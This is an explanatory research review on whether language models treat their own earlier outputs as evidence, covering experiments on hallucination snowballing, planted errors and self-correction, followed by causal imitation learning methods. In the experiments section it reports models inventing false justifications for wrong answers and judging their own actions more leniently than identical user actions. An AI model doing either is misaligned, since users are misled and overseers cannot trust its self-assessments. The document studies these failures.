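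## Do large language models take their own words as evidence?

Large language models build on their own mistakes. When researchers put an error into a model's earlier answers, models that reply without reasoning first tend to repeat it, leave it uncorrected or make further errors. Ortega and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has guessed a birth year later treats the guess as if an informed biographer had written it. It is much less clear that this is the cause. Simple copying and habits learned from polished text can produce the same behaviour, and most experiments so far can't distinguish between these causes.

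### What self-delusion predicts

At the food stand described earlier, cheeseburgers and tacos were equally likely, and employees named the right dish 98% of the time. A model that conditions on its own words gives each sentence the weight it would deserve from the people who usually write such sentences. The table adds an invented new employee, who is right 60% of the time, and two photographs of the menu:

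| What the model has written | Other evidence | Probability of cheeseburgers under conditioning | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's cheeseburgers" | None | 98% | 50% |
| "I'm new here, but I think it's cheeseburgers" | None | 60% | 50% |
| "It's cheeseburgers" | A blurred photo that makes tacos 99% likely | 33% | 1% |
| "It's cheeseburgers" | A clear photo that makes tacos 99.99% likely | 0.5% | 0.01% |

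A model's guess should therefore shift its later answers even though no evidence supports the guess. The shift should be smaller if the model marks the guess as a guess, or if the outside evidence is very strong.

Many experiments compare the effect of a sentence in the model's turn with that of the same sentence in the user's turn. Self-delusion doesn't firmly predict which will count for more, because in human text the better-informed person is usually the one answering in some settings, such as a helpline, and the one asking in others, such as an oral exam. A model could give less weight to its own guesses than to the user's statements and still be deluded, because a guess should have no weight at all as evidence about the world.

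### Snowballing hallucinations

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes/no questions of three kinds: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then explained their answer. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 17%. In one case, GPT-4 denied that 9677 was prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745. (It is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685.)

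The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a new session, such as whether 13 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These figures may overstate what the models knew, because every claim was false, so a model inclined to answer "No" would do well. Even so, ignorance is unlikely to explain most of the errors.

Self-delusion would explain these made-up factors. Someone who says that a number isn't prime has usually found a factor first, so in human text "No" is good evidence that a factor exists. The model wrote "No" without finding a factor and then had to supply one. Zhang and colleagues offer a looser explanation: models learn to continue a text consistently, so whatever reasons follow "No" have to support it. The experiment can't distinguish a model that treats its own "No" as evidence from one that only continues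 the text consistently.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed the errors about senators and greatly reduced the others. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved a claim that it could identify as false in a new session.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) looked for snowballing in long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported. In the largest, it was 2.85 times as likely. Differences in topic difficulty could also produce this pattern, so the paper repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. The ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71 but stayed above 1.

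This correlation may be confounded. A model may have learned a lot about a politician's career and nothing about her childhood. Two false claims about her childhood would then appear together even if neither caused the other.

### Errors planted in a model's history

Researchers can avoid that problem by choosing where the errors go. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong. They scored whether the model updated the total correctly, regardless of whether the previous total was right.

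The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on the hundredth turn. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, became less accurate as the errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*.

The models had both the dictionary and the previous total in their context, so despite the name, they can't have been deluded about a hidden fact. The wrong answers are, however, evidence of how careful the person answering is. A good predictor will predict another mistake from someone who has already made fifty, and when a model writes down that prediction, it makes the mistake itself. Sinha and colleagues similarly propose that the model produces the most likely continuation of a history full of errors.

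The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a written counter, which only required the model to add 1 each turn, stayed accurate where the running total had failed.

### The same error from the model and from the user

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. One example asks for 1 + 1 and gives the answer 3. When this answer was in the user's message, the model replied that the correct answer was 2. When it was in the model's own reply, the model ended its turn. Tsui measures the difference as

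$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

A value of 0% means that the error's position makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that answered without extended reasoning, and the value for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%.

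This comparison keeps the text identical, but it measures whether a model corrects an error, not whether it believes it. The evidence that 1 + 1 is 2 outweighs any writer's authority, so self-delusion alone should not persuade a model otherwise. The model may have stopped because its reply already looked complete, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the speaker and the error's position changed together and therefore makes no claim about authorship.

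Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, went from 4.5% to 79.3% correct, so it could still work out most of the answers.

Tsui traces the blind spot to fine-tuning data. In five common instruction datasets, the typical answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median answers contained 30 and 170 such words. Tsui attributes the difference to people's preference for polished answers, both when they write demonstrations and when they rate responses.

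This explanation is closer to confounding than it first appears. People correct many of their mistakes before anyone else sees the text, so the writer has often checked the sentences that remain in a finished answer. The model's unchecked sentences look the same. "Wait" signals that the writer has noticed a problem, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to marking a sentence as a guess.

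Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing a model's work in a new session to avoid the model's blind spot for its own mistakes, but does not measure whether avoiding the blind spot is why these reviews are better.

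Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put the model's supposed mistakes in earlier turns and then asked the question again, so the model could not simply stop. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on geometry problems, programming problems and controversial claims:

| | Error or opposing view in the model's earlier turns | Error or opposing view suggested by the user |
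|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy, geometry | 37% | 39% |
| Fall in accuracy, programming | 36% | 45% |
| Answers that switched sides on a controversial claim | 28% | 18% |

Errors attributed to the model did nearly as much harm as errors attributed to the user. Training to please people could explain why a model adopts a user's suggestion, but it explains less well why a model adopts an answer the user never endorsed. The larger effect on opinions isn't clearly a mistake, since a speaker who has taken a side on a controversial question normally sticks to it.

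Other results from this paper suggest copying. Nam and colleagues gave seven smaller models graduate-level questions with four possible answers, and planted a wrong answer chosen at random. After ten repetitions of the question and planted answer, between 75% and 99% of each model's wrong answers matched the planted one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In human conversation, someone who asks the same question ten times probably doubts the answer, so a model that interpreted the exchange as a real conversation should have become less confident in the planted answer.

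A model's original accuracy on a question was also only weakly related to its accuracy after the planted error. The theory predicts a stronger relationship, because models that weighed the planted answer against what they knew should have kept their correct answers to questions they could reliably solve.

Nam and colleagues also describe an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which users revealed a task a little at a time. Models often answered before they had enough information, and failed to recover even when the last message supplied everything they needed. This experiment is closer to the food stand, because the early answers were guesses about something only the user knew. But a task spread over many messages may also be harder to follow than a single complete request.

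### Repeated choices in a bandit game

In bandit games, self-delusion should cause latching, the repetition of losing choices. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (*LLMs are Greedy Agents*, 2025) had Google's Gemma 2 models choose among ten buttons after reading a list of earlier choices and rewards. The researchers generated the earlier choices at random and then repeated the last one up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, picked the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. A model with 27 billion parameters did so 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random choice.

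The small model's behaviour looks exactly like latching, but the model was more likely copying whatever appeared most often. Self-delusion should not fade as models grow, since predicting an informed player better brings a model closer to the conditional policy. The prompt also describes the player as a bandit algorithm, which has no inside knowledge, so a model that made full use of the prompt would not treat the earlier choices as informed. Schmied and colleagues compare the copying to the *copycat bias* of cloned policies and suspect that supervised pre-training causes it. One could test for latching by changing only the description of who made the earlier choices and checking whether the model repeats an expert's choices more than a random program's.

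Another problem was that the larger models soon settled on the best button they had found, and on average left about a third of the ten buttons untried after 50 rounds. This is poor exploration rather than self-delusion, because the payouts guided their choices. Weak reasoning doesn't fully explain the poor exploration. When the researchers told the 27-billion-parameter model to calculate a standard exploration rule, it correctly identified the rule's preferred button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and more often pressed the best button it had already tried.

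### Agents in a maze and a household

Two papers from late 2026 examine agents that take many steps towards a goal. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small maze with a key and a locked door. Each prompt showed the whole maze but none of the model's earlier moves, so the model couldn't treat those moves as evidence. Anything resembling self-delusion had to arise in the reasoning that preceded a single move.

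The researchers interrupted that reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was almost the same in the text before the model first named a move as its decision, so the model wasn't just repeating a choice it had already written down.

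Okcu and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with text from a different decision, and the forced move then followed the transplanted text. This shows that written reasoning strongly influences the move, not that the model mistakes it for information from somebody who knows more. Acting on words from a different situation resembles self-delusion, but reasoning is supposed to guide the move that follows it, and a model that ignored its own calculations would gain nothing from making them.

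The November paper, *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026), bears more directly on the question. It examines agents that imagine the result of each possible action and then score the actions. The agents worked in a text simulation of a household. In one case, an agent was standing at a bin and had just seen that it contained the CD it needed. It could take the CD or "go to" the same bin. The model imagined that going there would reveal the CD, and its score for this useless move rose from 6.82 to 7.47, above the 7.34 for taking the CD. When the researchers supplied the real result, "Nothing happens", the score dropped to 5.04.

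This single case has the structure of self-delusion, since the model wrote down an observation it had never made and then treated it as evidence, but it was not typical. Over 1,590 decisions, imagined results changed the accuracy of three models by between −1.2 and +0.1 percentage points, while real results raised it by 8.1 to 11.0 points. Accuracy fell by 5.2 to 8.2 points when the researchers attached each imagined result to the wrong action, which shows that the models did use the text. Imagined results attached to the right action probably had little effect because they mostly repeated what the model already expected.

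Imagining results raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on complete tasks from 81.3% to 90.3%, even though about two thirds of the objects it imagined finding weren't there. A note that only repeated what the agent had seen earlier produced two thirds of this gain. Chen and Chen conclude that a simulation mainly restates the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice. An agent can benefit from rereading its own words without learning anything new from them.

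### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning removed or greatly reduced the effect in the two experiments that tested it most directly. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on were equally accurate on the hundredth turn whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Prompting other models to work step by step had not produced this result. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may lead models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. They also suggest that earlier turns may have less influence because the software deletes the reasoning from them. The models' new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that didn't reason.

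In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected their own errors more often than the user's. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was one of the exceptions. Its blind spot was 49% on the easiest questions, compared with 83% for a similar model without that training.

These tasks favour reasoning because the model can work out the answer again from the question. Results are less encouraging when a model has to judge its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated actions in their own turns more leniently than identical actions in a user's message. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce this effect, which was strongest for actions the model had actually generated. Experiments that plant errors the model did not make may therefore underestimate how much it trusts its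 own.

### Is hidden context the cause?

None of these experiments varied what the writers of the training text knew, so none isolates hidden context as the cause. In 2024, Douglas and colleagues demonstrated self-delusion in a small network that played a padlock game, and named experiments on full-scale language models as a next step. Esanu argues that even models trained partly with human feedback, such as ChatGPT, remain exposed to self-delusion, but bases this on the theory and did not test it.

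Two other explanations don't require hidden context. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to learned associations between pieces of text. A mention of the *Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely to follow, whoever wrote the mention, and repeated wrong answers strengthen the association with a false outcome in the same way. This would explain why randomly chosen errors are so persuasive.

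The other explanation is *exposure bias*, in which a model's own small errors lead it into text unlike anything it was trained on. Esanu notes that researchers usually treat self-delusion and exposure bias as the same thing, but training on a wider range of human text could reduce only exposure bias. Exposure bias could explain some of the running-total results, since few documents contain a hundred additions with half of them wrong.

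These experiments are also poorly suited to detecting hidden context. To show that a model persists in an error it could have avoided, researchers choose questions it can answer, such as sums or connecting flights. This rules out ignorance, but it also removes the missing facts that self-delusion depends on. Only the work a writer did off the page, or how careful the writer was, may still be hidden. By contrast, a model that has made up a grandmother's birth year can't discover the error by checking its arithmetic. To find out whether it is deluded, researchers would have to compare how much its other predictions about her change when it invents the year and when someone who knew her supplies the same year.

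## Can the confounding be corrected from recorded text alone?

The confounding can't be corrected from recorded text alone without added assumptions about how the text was produced. Correction requires estimating what follows when the model chooses a word without the writer's information, but the text only records what followed when the writer chose it with that information. Research on *causal imitation learning*, which studies learners who see less than the expert did, has produced several sets of assumptions that make correction possible in driving and robotics, but ordinary text rarely meets them.

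### Why a record cannot be continued

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model predicts the expert's action, takes an action of its own, and is then shown what the expert would do next. This requires an expert who can respond to the model, so with recordings alone the method fails as soon as the model's action differs from the recorded one.

In the food stand example, cheeseburgers and tacos are equally likely, and employees name the right dish 98% of the time. A transcript from a taco stand opens with the employee saying "tacos". A model in training gives each dish a probability of 1/2, receives its loss for the word "tacos", and then samples "cheeseburgers". The transcript doesn't contain the customer's reply to "cheeseburgers", because the employee said "tacos".

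The developer might borrow a reply from another transcript that does open with "cheeseburgers", but nearly all of those come from stands that sell cheeseburgers. Customers object 90% of the time when "cheeseburgers" is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right, so the share of these transcripts that contain an objection is

$$0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 11.6\%$$

A model that says "cheeseburgers" without seeing the menu is wrong half the time, so customers will object in half of its conversations. But if it trained on replies borrowed from the recorded text, it would learn that customers usually accept its guesses.

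More transcripts would only make the 11.6% figure more precise. As with the driving log that left out the ice, the transcripts can't show how often customers will object to the model, because the same opening turns could come from a world with no hidden menu, where 11.6% of customers object regardless of what they hear.

The transcripts do narrow the answer a little. Suppose every conversation opened with "cheeseburgers", whatever the menu. Employees at half the stands said this anyway, and 11.6% of their customers objected. At the other half, the objection rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 5.8% and 55.8%. This range is 50 percentage points wide, which equals the share of transcripts that open with a different word. For a biographer's choice among 20 equally likely birth years, the range would be 95 points wide, which barely narrows the answer.

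In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem and concluded that the learner needs hypotheses about the hidden context. In causal imitation learning, these hypotheses take two main forms, either a diagram of what influences what or a source of variation that the hidden context doesn't affect.

### A test for whether an expert can be imitated

In 2020, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when a learner can match an expert who had more information. The learner has records of some variables and a causal diagram that includes the hidden ones. It never sees the outcome Y that measures success. The expert's performance is *imitable* if the records determine a policy π for which

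$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = P(y)$$

in every world that fits the diagram. Here do(π) means that the learner's policy picks the action in place of the expert.

The test is to delete every arrow that leaves the action, then look for a set Z of variables that blocks all remaining paths between the action and the outcome. The learner must be able to see the variables in Z, and the action must not affect them. If such a set exists, the learner succeeds by choosing each action as often as the expert does given Z; otherwise, no policy is guaranteed to succeed. This is the back-door condition from the icy-road example, but the learner no longer needs a record of skids because it only has to copy the expert's actions.

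Zhang and colleagues use drone recordings of a motorway to show how imitation can fail. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front. The light affects both what the driver behind does and which action is right, so it confounds the two, and adjusting for what the drone records can't remove the confounding. In their numerical version, the right choice between two actions depends on the light and the speeds together, and knowing the speeds alone doesn't make either action more likely to be right. The driver always chooses correctly, but a program that has only the speeds and takes each action exactly as often as the driver does is right half the time.

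If the arrow from the light to the outcome is removed, the driver still reacts to the light, but the light no longer affects success. The positions and speeds then block every path, and cloning works. Hidden context therefore prevents imitation only when it affects both the expert's choice and the outcome through a path that the learner's variables don't block.

The same test gives different answers for a restaurant review, depending on what counts as success:

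| The critic's choice | Hidden context | Success | Imitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Courgette" or "zucchini" | Where the critic grew up | The reader knows which vegetable it was | Yes |
| "Delicious" or "bland" | How the soup tasted | The reader learns how the soup tasted | No |
| "Delicious" or "bland" | How the soup tasted | The review reads like a critic's | Yes |

In the last row, success depends only on the words, so no arrow runs from the soup to the outcome. A perfect model that conditions on all its own words therefore reproduces the frequencies of human text, even though its reviews have no connection to any real soup.

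### When more information makes imitation worse

The learner can also go wrong by using too much of what it sees. In a second driving example, Zhang and colleagues add a car in the left lane. Its braking depends on the weather, which also affects the outcome, and on a tail light that the driver saw but the learner can't. The braking looks useful because it hints at what the driver saw. But a program that uses it to choose a speed makes that speed depend on the weather, which the driver's choice didn't.

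In the experiment, a program that used only the speed of the car in front matched the distribution of the driver's results almost exactly, with a total difference of 0.0018. When a program also used the left-hand car's braking, the difference was 0.29.

The standard language-model training loss rewards the model for using every earlier token that helps predict the next one, even if a causal diagram shows that the token should be left out.

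Zhang and colleagues also show that a learner can sometimes match the expert by using the actual probabilities in the records, even when the diagram alone fails the test. This requires a recorded variable that carries the action's whole effect on the outcome. In one example, the expert succeeds 82% of the time, and the learner achieves the same rate by always taking one fixed action, without acquiring any of the expert's information. On a forum, replies like "that fixed it" may not carry an answer's whole effect, because the answer can also help or mislead readers who never reply.

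### Ignoring an earlier guess

A writer makes many choices in succession, and a model's first guess changes the situation in which it makes the next one. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021) extended the test to such sequences in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. An older back-door test for sequences isn't enough, because it doesn't account for a difference between the expert and the imitator: the expert's first action carries information about the hidden context, and the imitator's doesn't. They construct a case that passes the older test, in which the expert always succeeds but every imitator succeeds only half the time.

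Their own test works backwards from the last action. At each step, it redraws the diagram as if the imitator were already choosing all later actions, then checks for a suitable set of variables. An action can also fail this check without harm if later actions cut off its influence on the outcome.

One of their small diagrams fits the food stand. Suppose an employee tells a caller which dish is on sale, a photo of the menu is then added to the record, and the employee confirms the caller's order. Employees name the right dish 98% of the time and always confirm the dish they named. The caller is satisfied if the order matches the photo.

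In these records, the confirmation always repeats the first answer. A model trained to imitate them with all the information available therefore learns to repeat its own first answer, whether or not there is a photo. Because that answer was a guess, it satisfies 50% of callers.

Under the test, the model should instead base its confirmation on the photo alone, because the photo blocks the path from the confirmation back through the first answer to the menu. Employees confirmed the dish in the photo 98% of the time, so a model that does the same satisfies 98% of callers, even though its first answer was still a guess. If the photo arrives only after the confirmation, the test fails and no policy can match the employees.

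Recorded data can therefore be enough to correct self-delusion in some cases, without new experiments or an expert to consult. But someone has to know that the first answer should not influence the confirmation. The transcripts don't show this, and the assumption would be wrong for other texts, such as a story that names its lighthouse keeper Maxwell in the first chapter and should still call him Maxwell in the last.

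### Adjustment over a thousand steps

Kumor and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm for finding the right variables, but on long tasks it must search a diagram with thousands of variables, and the set it returns keeps growing. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, shortened the search by assuming that all influences on a step, including hidden ones, come from the last k steps, and that the diagram looks the same at every step. Their algorithm analyses only k + 1 steps and applies the result to the whole task as a sliding window.

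They tested this on simulated robots in mazes. In one task, an ant-like robot had to reach a goal in the wind. The expert could sense which way the robot faced, while the imitator had only a compass that the wind disturbed. The adjusted methods ignored the compass, and the ordinary ones used it. After training, the researchers changed the wind. The humanoid robots in the other mazes faced tremors and a vibration sensor in place of the wind and the compass. These are the percentages of successful runs:

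| Task | Expert | Ordinary cloning | Adjusted cloning | Adjusted SQIL | Adjusted IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

SQIL and IQ-Learn are imitation methods that also let the program practise in the simulator, so only the two cloning columns show the results of learning from recordings alone. Adjustment helped cloning a great deal in the ant mazes and less in the medium humanoid maze, where small errors had more steps to compound. The last row is not very informative, because even the expert nearly always failed.

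Until the wind changed, the ordinary versions of the methods scored about as well as the adjusted ones, and sometimes better, because the compass did help predict what the expert would do. Tagor and colleagues conclude that tests under training conditions can't detect this kind of confounding. The equivalent test for a language model is its loss on unseen human text, which also can't show what happens when the model writes the earlier words itself.

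Windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best in the ant maze, and a window of 100 made most of the methods considerably worse. A short window is reasonable for a robot because physical forces such as wind act on it from moment to moment. But a crime novelist's knowledge of the murderer shapes both page 12 and page 300, and no short window contains both. Text also doesn't repeat the same diagram at every step, since a single sentence of a lab report can record both a choice and an observation.

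### Instruments for a windy flight

Econometrics, where researchers often can't list the hidden influences on people's decisions, offers a different approach to confounding. It uses an *instrument*, a recorded variable that shifts the supposed cause but has no connection with the confounder. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a pilot who tries to fly a small drone straight in a persistent wind. A gust pushes the drone to the left and is still turning it left at the next moment. In the recording, pilots therefore appear to steer further left when the drone is already on the left, and a program that clones them may do the same.

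Let X be the drone's position and Y its recorded change of heading, with positive numbers to the right. Suppose the pilot always steers back by half the distance from the centre, and that a gust U affects both position and heading:

$$X = Z + U \qquad Y = -0.5X + U$$

Z is the position to which the drone's earlier course would have brought it in still air. Assume that Z and U are independent, average zero, and vary equally, with a variance of 1. Fitting a straight line to the records in the ordinary way gives a slope of

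$$\frac{E[XY]}{E[X^2]} = \frac{-0.5 \times 2 + 1}{2} = 0$$

so the pilot seems not to steer back at all. If the variance of the gusts were 3, the slope would be +0.25, and a clone would steer away from the centre. Using Z as an instrument gives

$$\frac{E[ZY]}{E[ZX]} = \frac{-0.5}{1} = -0.5$$

which is the pilot's true policy. The gusts average out because they are unrelated to Z.

The instrument Z must be independent of the confounder, affect X, and affect Y only through X. Swamy and colleagues use the drone's previous state as the instrument, since a past position can't depend on a gust that hasn't happened yet. They offer one algorithm that uses a simulator and another, ResiduIL, that needs only recordings. Both did better than ordinary cloning in simulated control tasks.

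The nearest equivalent in text is noise that the writer didn't intend. If a passing lorry causes transcription software to get two consecutive words of an interview wrong, the words before the lorry arrived are unaffected and might serve as an instrument.

### Hidden context that lasts the whole document

A writer's knowledge usually affects the text from the first word. When an old colleague writes an obituary, memories of the dead woman shape even the opening sentence, so that sentence isn't independent of the confounder. In the flying example, this corresponds to a steady wind that has already affected Z. If Z is the same U plus an independent part with a variance of 1, the instrument formula gives −0.17 instead of −0.5, and no amount of further recording will correct the error.

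Swamy draws the same distinction between passing noise and a context that stays constant, such as a stop sign that the sensors missed. The order of events provides an instrumental variable "for free" to correct for passing noise, but Swamy recommends on-policy training when the context is constant.

Words also fit badly with the assumption that noise is *additive*, meaning that the recorded action is the intended action plus a disturbance. Swamy and colleagues note that without this assumption, an instrument generally gives only upper and lower limits. A gust can add five degrees to any heading, but nothing can be added to "cheeseburgers" to produce "tacos". Representing the choice by the probability of each word and letting the noise shift that doesn't solve the problem, because additive noise has to cause the same shift in every context. A disturbance that adds 0.1 to the probability of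 "time" is impossible after "Once upon a", where that probability is already nearly 1.

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, study noise that lasts several steps. When they made each disturbance affect three successive actions instead of two, earlier methods became much less accurate because the previous state was no longer independent of the noise. A state from further back can still be a valid instrument, and they provide a test for finding one. The test uses a candidate state to estimate the expert's policy, subtracts the estimated action from the recorded one, and checks whether the remainder is statistically independent of the candidate. Dependence suggests that the noise reaches back that far.

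With enough recordings, the test picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time in three simulated control tasks. But in a linear system where all the noise is Gaussian, every candidate passes the test, whether or not it is valid. Zeng and colleagues also expect the test to do worse if the pattern of confounding changes over time.

Going further back in the obituary doesn't help, because the writer's memories predate every sentence in it. A perfect test would therefore reject every candidate. Text from before the memories were formed would have to come from another document, and it would then be hard to argue that this text affects the obituary's last sentence only through the sentences in between.

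### Separating the expert's knowledge from noise

Real recordings can contain both kinds of hidden influence. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* gives the example of airline tickets. The people who set the profit margins know about seasons and coming events, which the data omit. The data also omit fluctuating operating costs, which change the final prices but which these people don't know about. A good imitator should reproduce the response to seasons and events and ignore the effect of the costs.

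The paper's method, DML-IL, assumes that the noise is additive and that noise at one moment is independent of noise k steps earlier. With $a_t$ for the recorded action, $h_t$ for the history up to that point and $h_{t-k}$ for the history up to k steps earlier, it looks for a policy π that satisfies

$$E[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0$$

The older history should not predict the policy's errors. The algorithm first learns to generate plausible recent histories from older ones. It then fits the policy to these generated histories, which are not correlated with the current noise.

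In a simulation of ticket pricing with 40 recordings of 500 steps each, DML-IL came closest to the expert. Ordinary cloning did little better than random choice, even when it could use the whole history. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL did about as well as a version of ResiduIL that did not try to infer the season, because history that old contains little information about the current season.

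The paper also proves a limit on how far the learner can fall short of the expert over T steps:

$$\text{shortfall} \leq T^2\,(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta)$$

Here ε is the error in solving the equation above, ν measures how weak the instrument is, and c depends on the noise. The remaining term, δ, measures how much of the expert's knowledge is missing from the history. More recordings can reduce ε but not δ.

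Even if text met all these assumptions, this method would not remove self-delusion. The policy it aims for is the average of what the expert would do, given the history:

$$\pi(h_t) = E[\pi_{\text{exp}}(s_t, \theta_t) \mid h_t]$$

The average treats every past action in the history as the expert's, including the learner's own. Without noise, the method reduces to ordinary cloning with a memory, which is how the imitator in the five-armed bandit came to treat a losing arm as the winning one. Noise in the recordings gives a learner the wrong model of what the expert does, whereas a self-deluded learner can predict the expert perfectly and goes wrong only when it starts to act. Ortega and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote, where they describe self-delusion as unrelated to the confounding of observational data.

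### A causal diagram of writing

The graphical methods can address self-delusion, as the confirmed order showed, but they need a diagram. An engineer can draw one for a robot because physics and the wiring determine what affects what. For a document, the diagram would have to show what the writer knew, which words report observations, and what the writer consulted at each point. It would also have to show the order in which the writer wrote the parts, which a finished text doesn't show.

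Transcripts from a single helpline are more promising. The company knows what appeared on its employees' screens, who spoke each line, and that nobody edited the conversation afterwards. It could draw a reasonable causal diagram and use it to test whether a model should ignore its own earlier guess once the customer has read out an error code. The diagram would be useless for other kinds of documents in a web corpus, such as sermons or recipes.

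None of the experiments behind these methods used text. Zhang and colleagues used driving data and images of handwritten digits, and the later papers used simulations. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about how much such a correction would improve a language model, even on a helpline.

### Speakers who were guessing

Some recorded text avoids the problem because the speaker had no hidden information. Suppose a new employee at the food stand can't see the menu and says "cheeseburgers" at random. The employee's word is unrelated to the menu, as the model's would be, so customers object in 50% of such conversations. A model trained only on transcripts like this could treat its own words as it treats the employee's and make no mistake. Economists call such accidents *natural experiments*, because circumstances, rather than a researcher, assigned the words at random.

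Guesses of this kind must be common in recorded conversation, but you can seldom tell from a transcript whether the speaker could see the menu. If the training data mix 90 informed employees with 10 who guess, "cheeseburgers" is right in 93.2% of the conversations where an employee says it (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50%), and the model learns to treat the word as almost as reliable as before. Sorting the transcripts by phrases such as "I'm new here, but I think" would find only the guesses that speakers admitted were guesses, but the model needs to learn what happens after a guess that sounds like knowledge.

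## Can the hidden context be inferred or added to the training data?

A robot can often infer the hidden context from how its surroundings respond to its actions. Most documents contain no such responses, so methods for text add information to the training data instead, such as where a document came from or what its writer may have been thinking. These additions often improve a model's predictions, but they remove the confounding only if they supply what the writer knew and the model still has that information when people use the model.

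### Learning the context from responses

Vuorio and colleagues train an inference network to work out the hidden context from the results of actions, and a policy to act as the expert did in that context. They train the inference network on the learner's own attempts at the task. The learner has no access to the hidden context, so its choices contain no information about it, and the network has to rely on the results.

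Let τ be a sequence of states and actions, q(θ | τ) the network's estimate of the context, and p(s′ | s, a, θ) a learned model of how the environment responds. Training makes this quantity as large as possible, averaged over the learner's attempts and over samples of θ from q:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{infer}} = E\Big[\log p(\theta) - \log q(\theta \mid \tau) + \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta)\Big]$$

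The sum rewards estimates that explain the results, and the other two terms discourage estimates that stray from the starting beliefs without good reason. The expert's policy doesn't appear in the formula. The trained network then estimates θ for each of the expert's recordings, and the policy learns to make the expert's actions likely given that estimate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clone}} = E\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\Big]$$

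This is ordinary behavioural cloning with θ as an extra input. In the five-armed bandit, the network might infer from a recording's payouts that arm 3 is probably the best, and the policy learns that the expert usually pulls the best arm. When the program acts by itself, it updates its estimate of the best arm after each result, as the interventional policy does.

In the bandit, the program closely matched the true interventional policy, although it needed more training than plain cloning. It also clearly beat plain cloning in three simulated control tasks. It matched DAgger, a method that consults the expert during training, in two of these tasks and came close in the third. DAgger had a particular advantage with an ant-like robot, which could set off the wrong way because its reading of the goal's direction was noisy.

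In another task, a simulated robot had to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. Plain cloning did as well as DAgger until the researchers made the robot's speed signal unreliable, so clear feedback had probably been enough to reveal the context.

### Recordings that contain every action

This method needs an environment to practise in. Vuorio and colleagues also prove that, under a strong assumption, an unlimited number of recordings is enough to determine the interventional policy without such an environment. The assumption is that within each recording, the hidden context stays fixed and every combination of state and action occurs infinitely often.

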